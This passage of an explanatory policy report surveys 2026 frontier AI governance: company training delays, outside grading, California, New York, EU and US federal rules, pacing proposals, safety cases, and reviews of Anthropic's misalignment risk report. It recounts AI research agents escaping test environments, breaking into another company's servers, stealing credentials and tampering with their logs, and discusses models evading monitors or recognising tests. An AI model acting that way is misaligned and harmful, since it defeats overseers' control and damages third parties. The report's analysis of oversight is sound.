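In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for GPT-6 Astra, and it treated the uncertainty as a reason for more protection. eWeek reports that the company tightened test environments, network access and permissions across its research systems and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, adds that OpenAI also moved resources to safety. The break-in at Hugging Face had happened only weeks earlier, so it's hard to know how much of this was a response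 to the threshold. OpenAI released Astra in September with stronger safeguards, as the policy allows. The UK's AI Security Institute later found its own tests supported the Critical rating.

This is a fairly good example of an if-then policy leading to action. But OpenAI has to test a model to find out whether it needs Critical safeguards, and the July break-in happened during a test with a similar purpose, so waiting for the result before protecting the test is too late. The second escape, in September, came after OpenAI had tightened its systems. Whatever the model's official level, it's difficult to argue that the company had sufficiently minimised the risks of development.

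OpenAI's next delay came on 28 September, when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because, in the words of its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and that OpenAI needed to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. The delay had little to do with a capability threshold, and a policy that covers only capabilities would miss this problem because it concerns how the model tends to behave.

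### What Anthropic delayed in November

Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after incidents in July, Nolan reported. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a further delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. But he argues that developers need to slow down enough to get through the most dangerous period safely, and proposes laws to that end.

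Press accounts differ on what Anthropic stopped. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported a pause in the general release of new advanced models. But in his essay, quoted in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026), Amodei says that Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Anthropic had not begun to train that model, so it could not yet have released it. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the start moved from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and that Anthropic's existing models remain available.

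Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident prompted Anthropic's decision to delay training, and that the company will wait longer if necessary. It is also moving more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to safety. Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*, adds that the company is replacing third-party parts of its software to make its model weights harder to steal.

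The other new measure is a waiting period, which Anthropic calls an experiment. For 14 days after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. This gives staff time to examine the model first, and the research can continue with older models.

Forecasters therefore expect the wait to have a modest effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a wait kept in place throughout a period of rapid AI progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that the wait would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 37 days. They used a model from the AI Futures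 Project, where Lifland works, so the two estimates aren't independent.

The training delay is estimated to matter even less. Lifland thinks it would postpone dangerous abilities by slightly more than his estimate of two or three days. Amodei, however, calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Both can be right, because a delay can erase much of one company's lead while barely changing when the technology arrives. Lifland's figure also leaves out what Anthropic does with the time. Improving security during those six weeks could prevent a theft, even if dangerous abilities arrive only three days later.

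Some critics think these measures are far too small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and wants the car to stop rather than slow down a little. He supposes that Claude might take six more generations to reach the most dangerous abilities after AI starts improving itself, in which case six waits of 14 days would add up to only 12 weeks.

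OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future* a few hours after Amodei's essay. The statement calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Deutscher reports that OpenAI has also taken a step similar to Anthropic's with its next flagship model. This weakens the claim that a company that slows down will fall behind its rivals, at least for short delays and between these two companies.

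Version 3.4 required neither the training delay nor the 14-day wait, so Anthropic deserves credit for going beyond its policy. It can also end the experiment whenever it likes. It had gone public on 19 November, raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*), so its managers must now answer to public shareholders if a delay becomes expensive.

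### How outsiders grade the companies

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index, published in July, compares nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent each company a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best, choosing how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the areas to get an overall score, on a scale where an A is 4.0 and a C is 2.0.

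| Company | Overall grade | Score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

Small differences between letter grades mean little. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition, but its new score is only 0.02 below the cutoff for a C+. The gap between the top three companies and the rest is more informative, because a rule that one company follows doesn't restrict models from companies without such a rule. The institute found that Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had no published safety framework.

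Existential safety covers companies' readiness for AI that could match or exceed human abilities. Reviewers considered each company's strategy, its monitoring and control of models it uses internally, its safety research and its support for outside researchers. No company got more than a D+. Reviewers gave some credit for research on interpretability and on monitoring models' written reasoning, but objected that "detection is not prevention".

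The institute campaigns for stricter rules on AI, which probably affects what it measures. Its indicators include whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable, and whether the company took part in the institute's own survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the experts share the institute's worries. It also reports Mistral's objection that the method penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add their own safety controls.

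The experts also had to take companies' official statements as true because they could check few of them. A company that publishes a lot can therefore score better than a more careful one that publishes little. The evidence predates the Hugging Face break-in, both threshold decisions and the November delays, so the grades reflect neither the worst failures nor the most cautious decisions of 2026. But the institute's leanings alone are unlikely to explain the low marks for existential safety. Anthropic says in its own policy, revised five weeks after the evidence cutoff, that it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced".

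## What does the law require, and who can stop a dangerous model?

Anthropic's board can change the company's safety policy, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind can change theirs. Laws take away some of that freedom. California, New York and the European Union have broadly similar rules on which companies are covered, what they must do before releasing a model, and what they must report, but only the EU has given a regulator the power to take a model off the market.

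### California's "trust but verify" law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their assessment of its catastrophic risks. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

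Under SB 53, a company still writes its own safety framework. The law makes the commitments in that framework enforceable until the company changes them, but the company can weaken them if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, when the law was already in force.

California's SB 53 requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but the law doesn't give anyone the power to block a model.

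*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. AI changes so quickly that lawmakers may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. SB 53 therefore relies on companies, which hold much of the expertise, to choose their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them. Government bodies can then check what the companies say, and lawmakers can use the evidence to write better rules.

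The Carnegie report supports this approach but identifies three weaknesses. California needs more capable evaluators, since the state can't verify much without them. It needs to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. It has not yet worked out how to handle AI that fully automates AI research. Two of the report's writers have since moved to organisations with a direct interest in the law, one to the Office of Emergency Services and one to Anthropic.

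The report also discusses how detailed the companies' frameworks should be. Vague promises are hard to enforce. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework didn't require them in that case.

A threshold based on computing operations also becomes less effective as algorithms improve. If they became three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example of a normal year, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations two years later using about 1.1 × 10²⁵. SB 53 wouldn't count the new model as a frontier model.

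### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar thresholds and duties. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. The legislature's original bill would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor's amendments removed that prohibition. Illinois has a law, SB 315, which Ziosi describes as another framework inspired by California's.

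The EU's AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has met or will meet the EU threshold.

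Article 55 sets out the main safety duties for these models. Companies must test them, including by attacking them, and assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply. Companies that sign it promise to send the EU's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, but companies that refuse must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they comply.

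The duties began in August 2025, although models already on the market have until August 2027. The Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, so by December it had held its powers for only four months. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall it. But the Act doesn't require companies to get permission before releasing a model, so the Commission may have to act after millions of people have started using it. Withdrawing an open-weight model would also do little about the copies people had already downloaded.

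| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Begins January 2027 | In force, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| Main coverage | Over 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Similar | Over 10²⁵ operations, with no revenue test |
| By the time of release | Publish a framework and a risk summary | Similar | Test the model, reduce systemic risks and secure it |
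| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay", with deadlines of 2 to 15 days in the code |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Power to withdraw a model | No | No | Yes |

California and the EU differ more in their penalties than in the duties they impose. For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, California's maximum penalty for one violation, $1 million, equals 26 minutes of revenue. The EU's maximum would be $600 million, or about 11 days of revenue. Even that might not deter a company that expected to gain more by releasing a model before its competitors, so the power to withdraw the model also matters.

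### When is an incident serious?

Article 55 requires companies to report serious incidents, but the Act's definition of a "serious incident" leaves room for dispute. It lists death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. It also refers to an incident or malfunction of an AI *system*, although Article 55 regulates *models*.

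On a narrow reading, a company has to report only when one of the listed harms has happened. It would not have to report a model that escaped its test environment and did little damage. One advantage of this reading is certainty, since a company facing a large fine should be able to tell what the law demands. It also spares the AI Office thousands of reports about trivial failures.

The code of practice supports a broader reading. It gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including a cyberattack or the theft of the model's weights, even by the model itself. The deadline is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, and 15 for most other serious harm. The case for reporting breaches early is that regulators need to learn from near misses if they are to prevent the first disaster.

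Whether the Hugging Face break-in had to be reported depends on how the rules are read. Agents took over servers and stole credentials, which looks like a serious breach under the code, but nobody died and no critical infrastructure failed. The Act also doesn't apply to research and testing before a model reaches the market, and OpenAI never meant to release the research model that did most of the damage. OpenAI could therefore argue that it had no duty to report that model's part in the attack. Someone could reply that the exemption shouldn't cover a test that reached another company's computers.

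California's definition has similar gaps. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and the developer wasn't running a test designed to provoke deception. Some of the agents tried to tamper with their logs, so OpenAI arguably had to report this. A reporting rule should clearly cover the most notable AI security incident of the year.

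A short deadline also helps little if the company doesn't know what has happened. OpenAI disclosed its role the day after linking its agents to the Hugging Face incident, which would have met even New York's 72-hour limit. By then, nearly eight weeks had passed since the first warning sign.

### What binds companies in Washington

The United States has no comparable federal law. In 2023 President Biden used emergency industrial powers to make developers report on training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Executive measures don't need Congress, so presidents can introduce and cancel them quickly.

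| Federal measure | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Voluntary for companies |
| White House National Policy Framework for AI | Proposed |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary |
| Order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official usage | Binding on federal agencies |
| Great American AI Act | Proposed |
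| FRONTIER Act | Proposed |

CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, tests frontier models with their developers' cooperation. It has found weaknesses in Anthropic's filters and can find dangerous abilities in a model, but it can't forbid a release. Trump's executive order on AI left testing voluntary, and Amodei argued in June that it should be mandatory for cyber and biological risks, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

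The White House (2026) has also proposed a National Policy Framework for AI, but the framework has not become law and places no duties on developers.

Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, after a summer of escapes and break-ins. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control the accord calls for: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives all their reports.

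These are sensible measures, and some address failures that had just happened. The first layer, for instance, should ensure that models don't break into computer systems. But the accord creates no legal requirement, unlike the executive order on the government's vocabulary signed the same day. Trump said AI companies should police themselves and called the accord "morally binding". His adviser David Sacks presented it as companies accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei called it only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

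### The bills before Congress

The Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. It would override state AI laws for three years, and a safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The draft would also write existing federal AI programmes into law, which would make them harder for a president to abolish (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026).

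In July, Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as drawn from the earlier draft. Its requirements grow with the size of the developer and include published information about models, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. One sponsor, Scott Franklin, said it targets only a "handful" of companies (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

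Anthropic was meanwhile circulating its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only if there were a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

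Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to issue a blocking order, and the court would decide every question without deferring to the department or to independent evaluators. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) notes that the court would have to consider how the order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft didn't tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

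The word "imminent" is a particular problem for biological risks, because an attacker needs months to turn a model's advice into a weapon. If the government has to wait until an attack is close, the attacker will already have the advice, and blocking the model will achieve little.

The draft's independent evaluators would have 72 hours to warn the Commerce Department of an imminent risk. But they could certify themselves, and the developer could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. The FRONTIER Act sets standards for evaluators, which should make it harder to compete this way.

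Both bills would override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Anthropic's bill would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thinks the bill would therefore make it harder to block a model than under existing law. Because the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, only Congress could strengthen the rules. Hashim finds this indefensible from a company that expects AI to advance so quickly.

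Hashim thinks the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in its rules on company security, escaped models and automated AI research. A court hearing would also protect developers from a president who wanted to punish one of them, and Hashim says the administration had already targeted Anthropic. But a law could guard against political abuse by allowing a quick appeal, without making the government prove its case before it can block a dangerous release. After the criticism, Anthropic said the draft's language on state laws was imprecise and that it would revise it.

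### Amodei's five principles

The October draft was weaker than what Anthropic had asked for in June. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed giving the government authority to "block or deter" dangerous deployments, with penalties that were based on worldwide revenue and rose for repeated violations. It also opposed overriding state laws unless Congress passed something at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposal.

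Amodei's essay of 30 November returned to a stronger position. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports them in detail:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, test every frontier model. The government can block a release, and can also block training or internal use.
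3. Companies give embedded evaluators roughly the same access as employees.
4. A "speed limit" prevents AI from improving itself without human involvement.
5. The law moderates how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

The second principle goes well beyond SB 53. It also covers research models inside companies, which the EU's withdrawal power largely misses. The worst incidents of 2026 happened inside companies, where a regulator that controls only what reaches the market can't stop a dangerous model. Amodei also wants a well-defined administrative process so that officials can't make secret or arbitrary decisions.

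These are principles for a law, and much depends on the wording, as Anthropic's own draft had shown six weeks earlier. A law would also have to pass Congress, where Democrats will control both houses from January 2027. A spokesperson for their Senate leader has promised to make AI a top priority. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects Trump to veto whatever they pass, and overriding him would take a two-thirds majority in each house. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan is more hopeful that some Republicans, having seen the consequences of doing nothing, will cooperate.

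### A regulator run by the industry

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led body that would vet models before release and could slow the whole industry if necessary (Constantin 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). He based the idea on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The same month, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that the industry and the administration might soon agree on something similar.

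The White House drafted an order for a joint public-private regulator, but the plan stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves first. OpenAI confirmed in mid-September that the three were working on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

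They now plan to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, certify auditors and spell out how companies should carry out promises they have already made. The organisers are still debating whether it should test models itself, because some doubt that CAISI has the resources to do enough.

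Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody has said how the authority would enforce its standards. FINRA can fine a firm or expel it, and expulsion is a serious threat because the law requires most brokers to belong. A federal agency also supervises FINRA and approves its rules. If the authority lacked those features, an AI company that disliked a ruling could leave. Shared standards could still be useful, because a company that falls short is easier to spot when everyone measures safety the same way.

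### How a government could slow development

Amodei's fourth and fifth principles would need detailed rules. More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies have signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* responds with four options it calls tentative.

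The simplest option is a temporary pause on making frontier models more capable. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers, leaving none for training. Companies would keep earning money from existing models, and human researchers could still find ways to run those models more efficiently.

A second option would allow some development. Companies might have to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research, leaving up to 5% for improving capabilities. An auditor would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities work, so the project suggests making companies publish nearly all the results and code from the safety share. Competitors could then copy the work of any company that secretly used that share to improve its models.

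The third is a stricter version of Anthropic's 14-day wait. Companies could use AI for AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier, about 20 times as long as Anthropic's wait. This would delay when a model became capable enough to sabotage research or shape its successor to its own ends. Auditors would have to decide which of a company's uses of AI counted as AI research.

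The project's favourite option is a legal limit on risk. Independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would prevent that chance from exceeding, for example, 1% a month. Companies could then develop AI faster by becoming safer, which the other options don't reward. But assessors would have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened, under pressure from companies to keep the estimate low. A hostile government could also abuse such a subjective test more easily than a fixed limit on computing power.

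The 1% figure is alarming. If three companies each ran an independent 1% risk every month, the chance of at least one catastrophe within 17 months would be about 40%. The project acknowledges that a 1% risk is enormous compared with aviation, where the US regulator's limit for a catastrophic failure is one in a billion per flight-hour. It suggests 1% because it assumes that an unrestrained race would be even more dangerous, with a 75% chance of AI taking over. People who think 75% is far too high may see little need for such drastic rules, and those who accept it may wonder why anyone should be allowed to continue.

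### Who would the rules hurt?

Large companies can afford lawyers, auditors and safety teams more easily than small ones, so regulation could protect large companies from competition. The usual response is to set high thresholds that exempt smaller companies. Anthropic's June proposal would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, from companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending.

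That reply is less convincing for the industry's own standards authority, because three of the largest developers would help decide what counts as a frontier model and which auditors are acceptable. Some people in the industry fear that this will shut out competitors, especially open-source developers. Meta and many open-source developers don't expect to face the first round of assessments, but they could still have to meet standards they had little part in writing. A public regulator could be lobbied too, but it wouldn't compete with the companies it regulated.

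Rules can also delay useful work. If the government holds back a model for three months, researchers who could have used it to develop a drug also wait three months. Filters have already made one leading model unusable for professional biology. The case for accepting some delay is strongest where the harm would be irreversible, and much weaker for ordinary mistakes that a company can fix after release. SB 53 avoids most of this delay because it requires companies to provide information but lets them release models when they like. For the same reason, it can't prevent a company from releasing a dangerous model.

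The objection about China is harder to answer. If American companies slow down and Chinese ones don't, the most capable models may eventually come from developers that American law can't reach. Amodei proposes combining regulation at home with strict controls on the chips and manufacturing equipment China can buy, limits on its remote use of data centres, and better protection against theft and distillation. The AI Futures Project adds that slower American progress would also slow China down, because Chinese developers would have less capable models to copy and less advanced algorithms to steal.

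This argument is fairly persuasive while Chinese developers are behind and learn a lot from American models. It would be less persuasive if they caught up, and the project would relax its risk limit if China accelerated. The objection also applies more to a long pause than to testing and incident reports, which don't have to reduce a company's lead by much.

### What reaches across borders

American developers have to follow the EU's rules for models they offer there, and running one set of tests for all markets is often simpler. A company could instead keep a model out of Europe, which would protect Europeans from some kinds of misuse but not from a pandemic or an attack launched from elsewhere.

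On 22 September 2026, 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI. The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the UN Security Council that his company would slow down, and asked for national and international standards. Neither statement created an authority that could inspect a company or stop a model.

The United States and China have taken a smaller, more practical step. During a Chinese state visit in September, the White House moved to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in his essay. In July, four days passed between Hugging Face's disclosure of an attack and OpenAI's discovery that its own agents were responsible. If an escaped agent broke into a government network in Beijing, a similar delay could leave officials there wondering whether Washington had ordered it. A quick call could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding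 if the developer had noticed the escape and told its own government.

China's rules are stricter than America's in one respect. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering many generative AI services to the public, and officials can order a service to stop. But the assessments concentrate on political and other prohibited content, and the rules don't cover research that a company keeps from the public. A national safety framework published in 2025 discusses loss of control and weapons, but it is guidance rather than law.

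These controls also apply mainly to services in China. The government could order Moonshot to close its chatbot, but downloaded copies of its open-weight model Kimi K3 would still work.

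## Who checks what the companies say?

California and the EU rely heavily on documents in which companies assess their own models. The companies know those models best, but they have the most to lose if an assessment is alarming. Even honest staff can convince themselves that a model they have spent a year building is safe, so somebody else needs to check their reasoning.

### What goes into a safety case

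Engineers in dangerous industries often set out their reasoning in a safety case. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, and it has since spread to aircraft, cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

A safety case consists of claims, the evidence for them, and arguments for why the evidence is good enough. Suppose a company wants an AI agent to read invoices and prepare payments for staff to approve.

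| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Main claim | The agent is very unlikely to cause the company to pay a criminal |
| Supporting claim | The agent can't make payments itself |
| Evidence | The bank lists no payment permissions for the agent, and 500 test payments from its account failed |
| Supporting claim | Staff notice when an invoice has the wrong bank details |
| Evidence | In a trial, staff caught 194 of 200 altered invoices |
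| Argument | A criminal gets paid only if staff approve a false invoice, and they catch 97% of those |

An inspector can challenge each part separately. Staff who know they are in a trial may be more careful than usual. The inspector might also discover that the agent can edit the company's list of suppliers. The agent could then change the bank details on both the invoice and the list, and staff who compared the two would see a match. All the evidence would still be correct, but it would no longer support the main claim.

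### What safety engineers object to

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety policies. Feakins and colleagues at the University of York argued in March 2026 that AI researchers had borrowed the name and basic idea of safety cases but left out much of the practice.

In one AI template, for example, the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack is supported directly by evidence, such as the model failing some hacking tests. The template includes no argument linking the two. Somebody still has to explain why failing those tests means there is no risk, and that is usually the hardest part.

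Their main objection is that AI safety cases usually start too late. In established practice, engineers start the safety case when they start designing the system and keep updating it until the system is retired. AI developers mostly wait until a model is finished, then argue that testers couldn't find anything badly wrong with it. Aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout their development, and test flights without a crash are only a small part of their safety case.

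The events of 2026 support this objection. A safety case about release wouldn't have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a test. But the comparison with aircraft has limits. Engineers understand why engines fail, so they know which decisions make an engine safer. AI developers often can't explain why a model did something, so they would have much less to write in the early chapters.

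Feakins and colleagues also think a safe organisation matters more as AI systems become more capable and harder to understand, and they disagree with AI researchers who imply that a company's culture matters only for less capable systems. OpenAI's staff, for example, let a test continue after a security alert, a failure that no study of the model alone would have predicted.

Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, makes the more basic complaint that safety cases are bad for people's reasoning. He thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Someone whose job is to argue that a system is safe may well stop looking for reasons to think it isn't. Feakins and colleagues reply that making a proper safety case involves collecting evidence about risks throughout development. They accept that a badly made one becomes "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise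 in approving whatever the company already wanted to do.

### Anthropic's eight claims about misalignment

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) works much like a safety case. Its section on misalignment mainly covers Mythos 5 and a model called Model 2, and depends on eight claims. Some concern "pervasive" misalignment, which would affect a model's behaviour generally, and others concern "context-dependent" misalignment, which would appear only in certain situations.

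None of the eight can rest on measurement alone. The table separates what testers could measure from what Anthropic has to judge.

| Anthropic's claim | Measurement | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly | How often they evade monitors in tests | Whether they hid any skill |
| Expected harm from known misalignment is low | How often the known behaviour occurs | How much damage it could do |
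| Unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Results of alignment tests and training experiments | Whether those results apply to these models |
| Expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment is low | Behaviour in the situations tested | Behaviour in all the others |
| Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | How many staged attacks the monitors catch | Whether real attacks would look similar |
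| Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment | Very little, without a known case to study | Nearly everything |
| Anthropic has considered the threats well enough | Nothing directly | Everything |
| Risk from misalignment that somebody engineers on purpose is low | How well security holds up in tests | Who might try, and how |

Readers have to choose their own numbers for phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely". One reader might put the chance of unknown pervasive misalignment at 1% and give the safeguards a 70% chance of preventing a catastrophe if it exists. The chance of misalignment without effective protection is then 0.3%. Another reader might choose 5% and 55%, which gives 2.25%, more than seven times as high.

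Four kinds of evidence support the claim that unknown pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely": experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers designed training to go wrong, an examination of how Anthropic trained these models, and Anthropic's tests of their alignment. Each alone supports "unlikely" at most. Together they can make a stronger case, but only if they are reasonably independent. Suppose a reader starts at even odds and each kind of evidence triples the odds that the model has no hidden misalignment. If the four are independent, the odds become 81 to 1, which leaves about a 1.2% chance of hidden misalignment. If all four depend on the same mistaken assumption, they count as one, and the chance is 25%.

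Anthropic lists four limitations:

1. Models may have stronger covert abilities than it believes.
2. Their abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models get bigger.
3. Models may recognise tests more often than it believes.
4. Some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

If models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, several of its claims weaken, because they all depend on tests. Anthropic also had Claude review the risk assessment. Claude may well notice gaps in the logic, but it can't give an independent opinion on whether Claude models are trustworthy.

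The Risk Report seems to be more than a formality, though. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It kept its estimate of the risk from automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because its models had outgrown its best tests. Thezvi, who was sceptical of these reports at first, is now grateful for them because Anthropic disclosed alarming information it could have withheld.

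### What METR found in Anthropic's reports

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports, and its reviews show that a company can reach a correct conclusion without giving enough evidence for it. In its February Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research. METR (2026) agreed in May, but for different reasons. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff, in which it counted a missing answer as a "no". METR criticised the survey's small sample and its framing, and said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It agreed because of its own tests of the model and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field.

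METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of AI greatly accelerating research before fully automating it, which was the main question six months later. METR expected Anthropic to revise the February report after the review, so the criticism probably improved what the public could read. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that the reviewers didn't consider whether Anthropic was right to leave out the non-public evidence it had relied on.

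In October, METR reviewed the misalignment section of the August report. The reviewers had only Anthropic's internal version, and describe their work as "relatively lightweight" (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication, but did neither. After hearing the company's comments, the reviewers made only minor changes, which did not alter their conclusions. Reviewers with this kind of access can find mistakes in a company's argument, but are unlikely to find anything the company left out.

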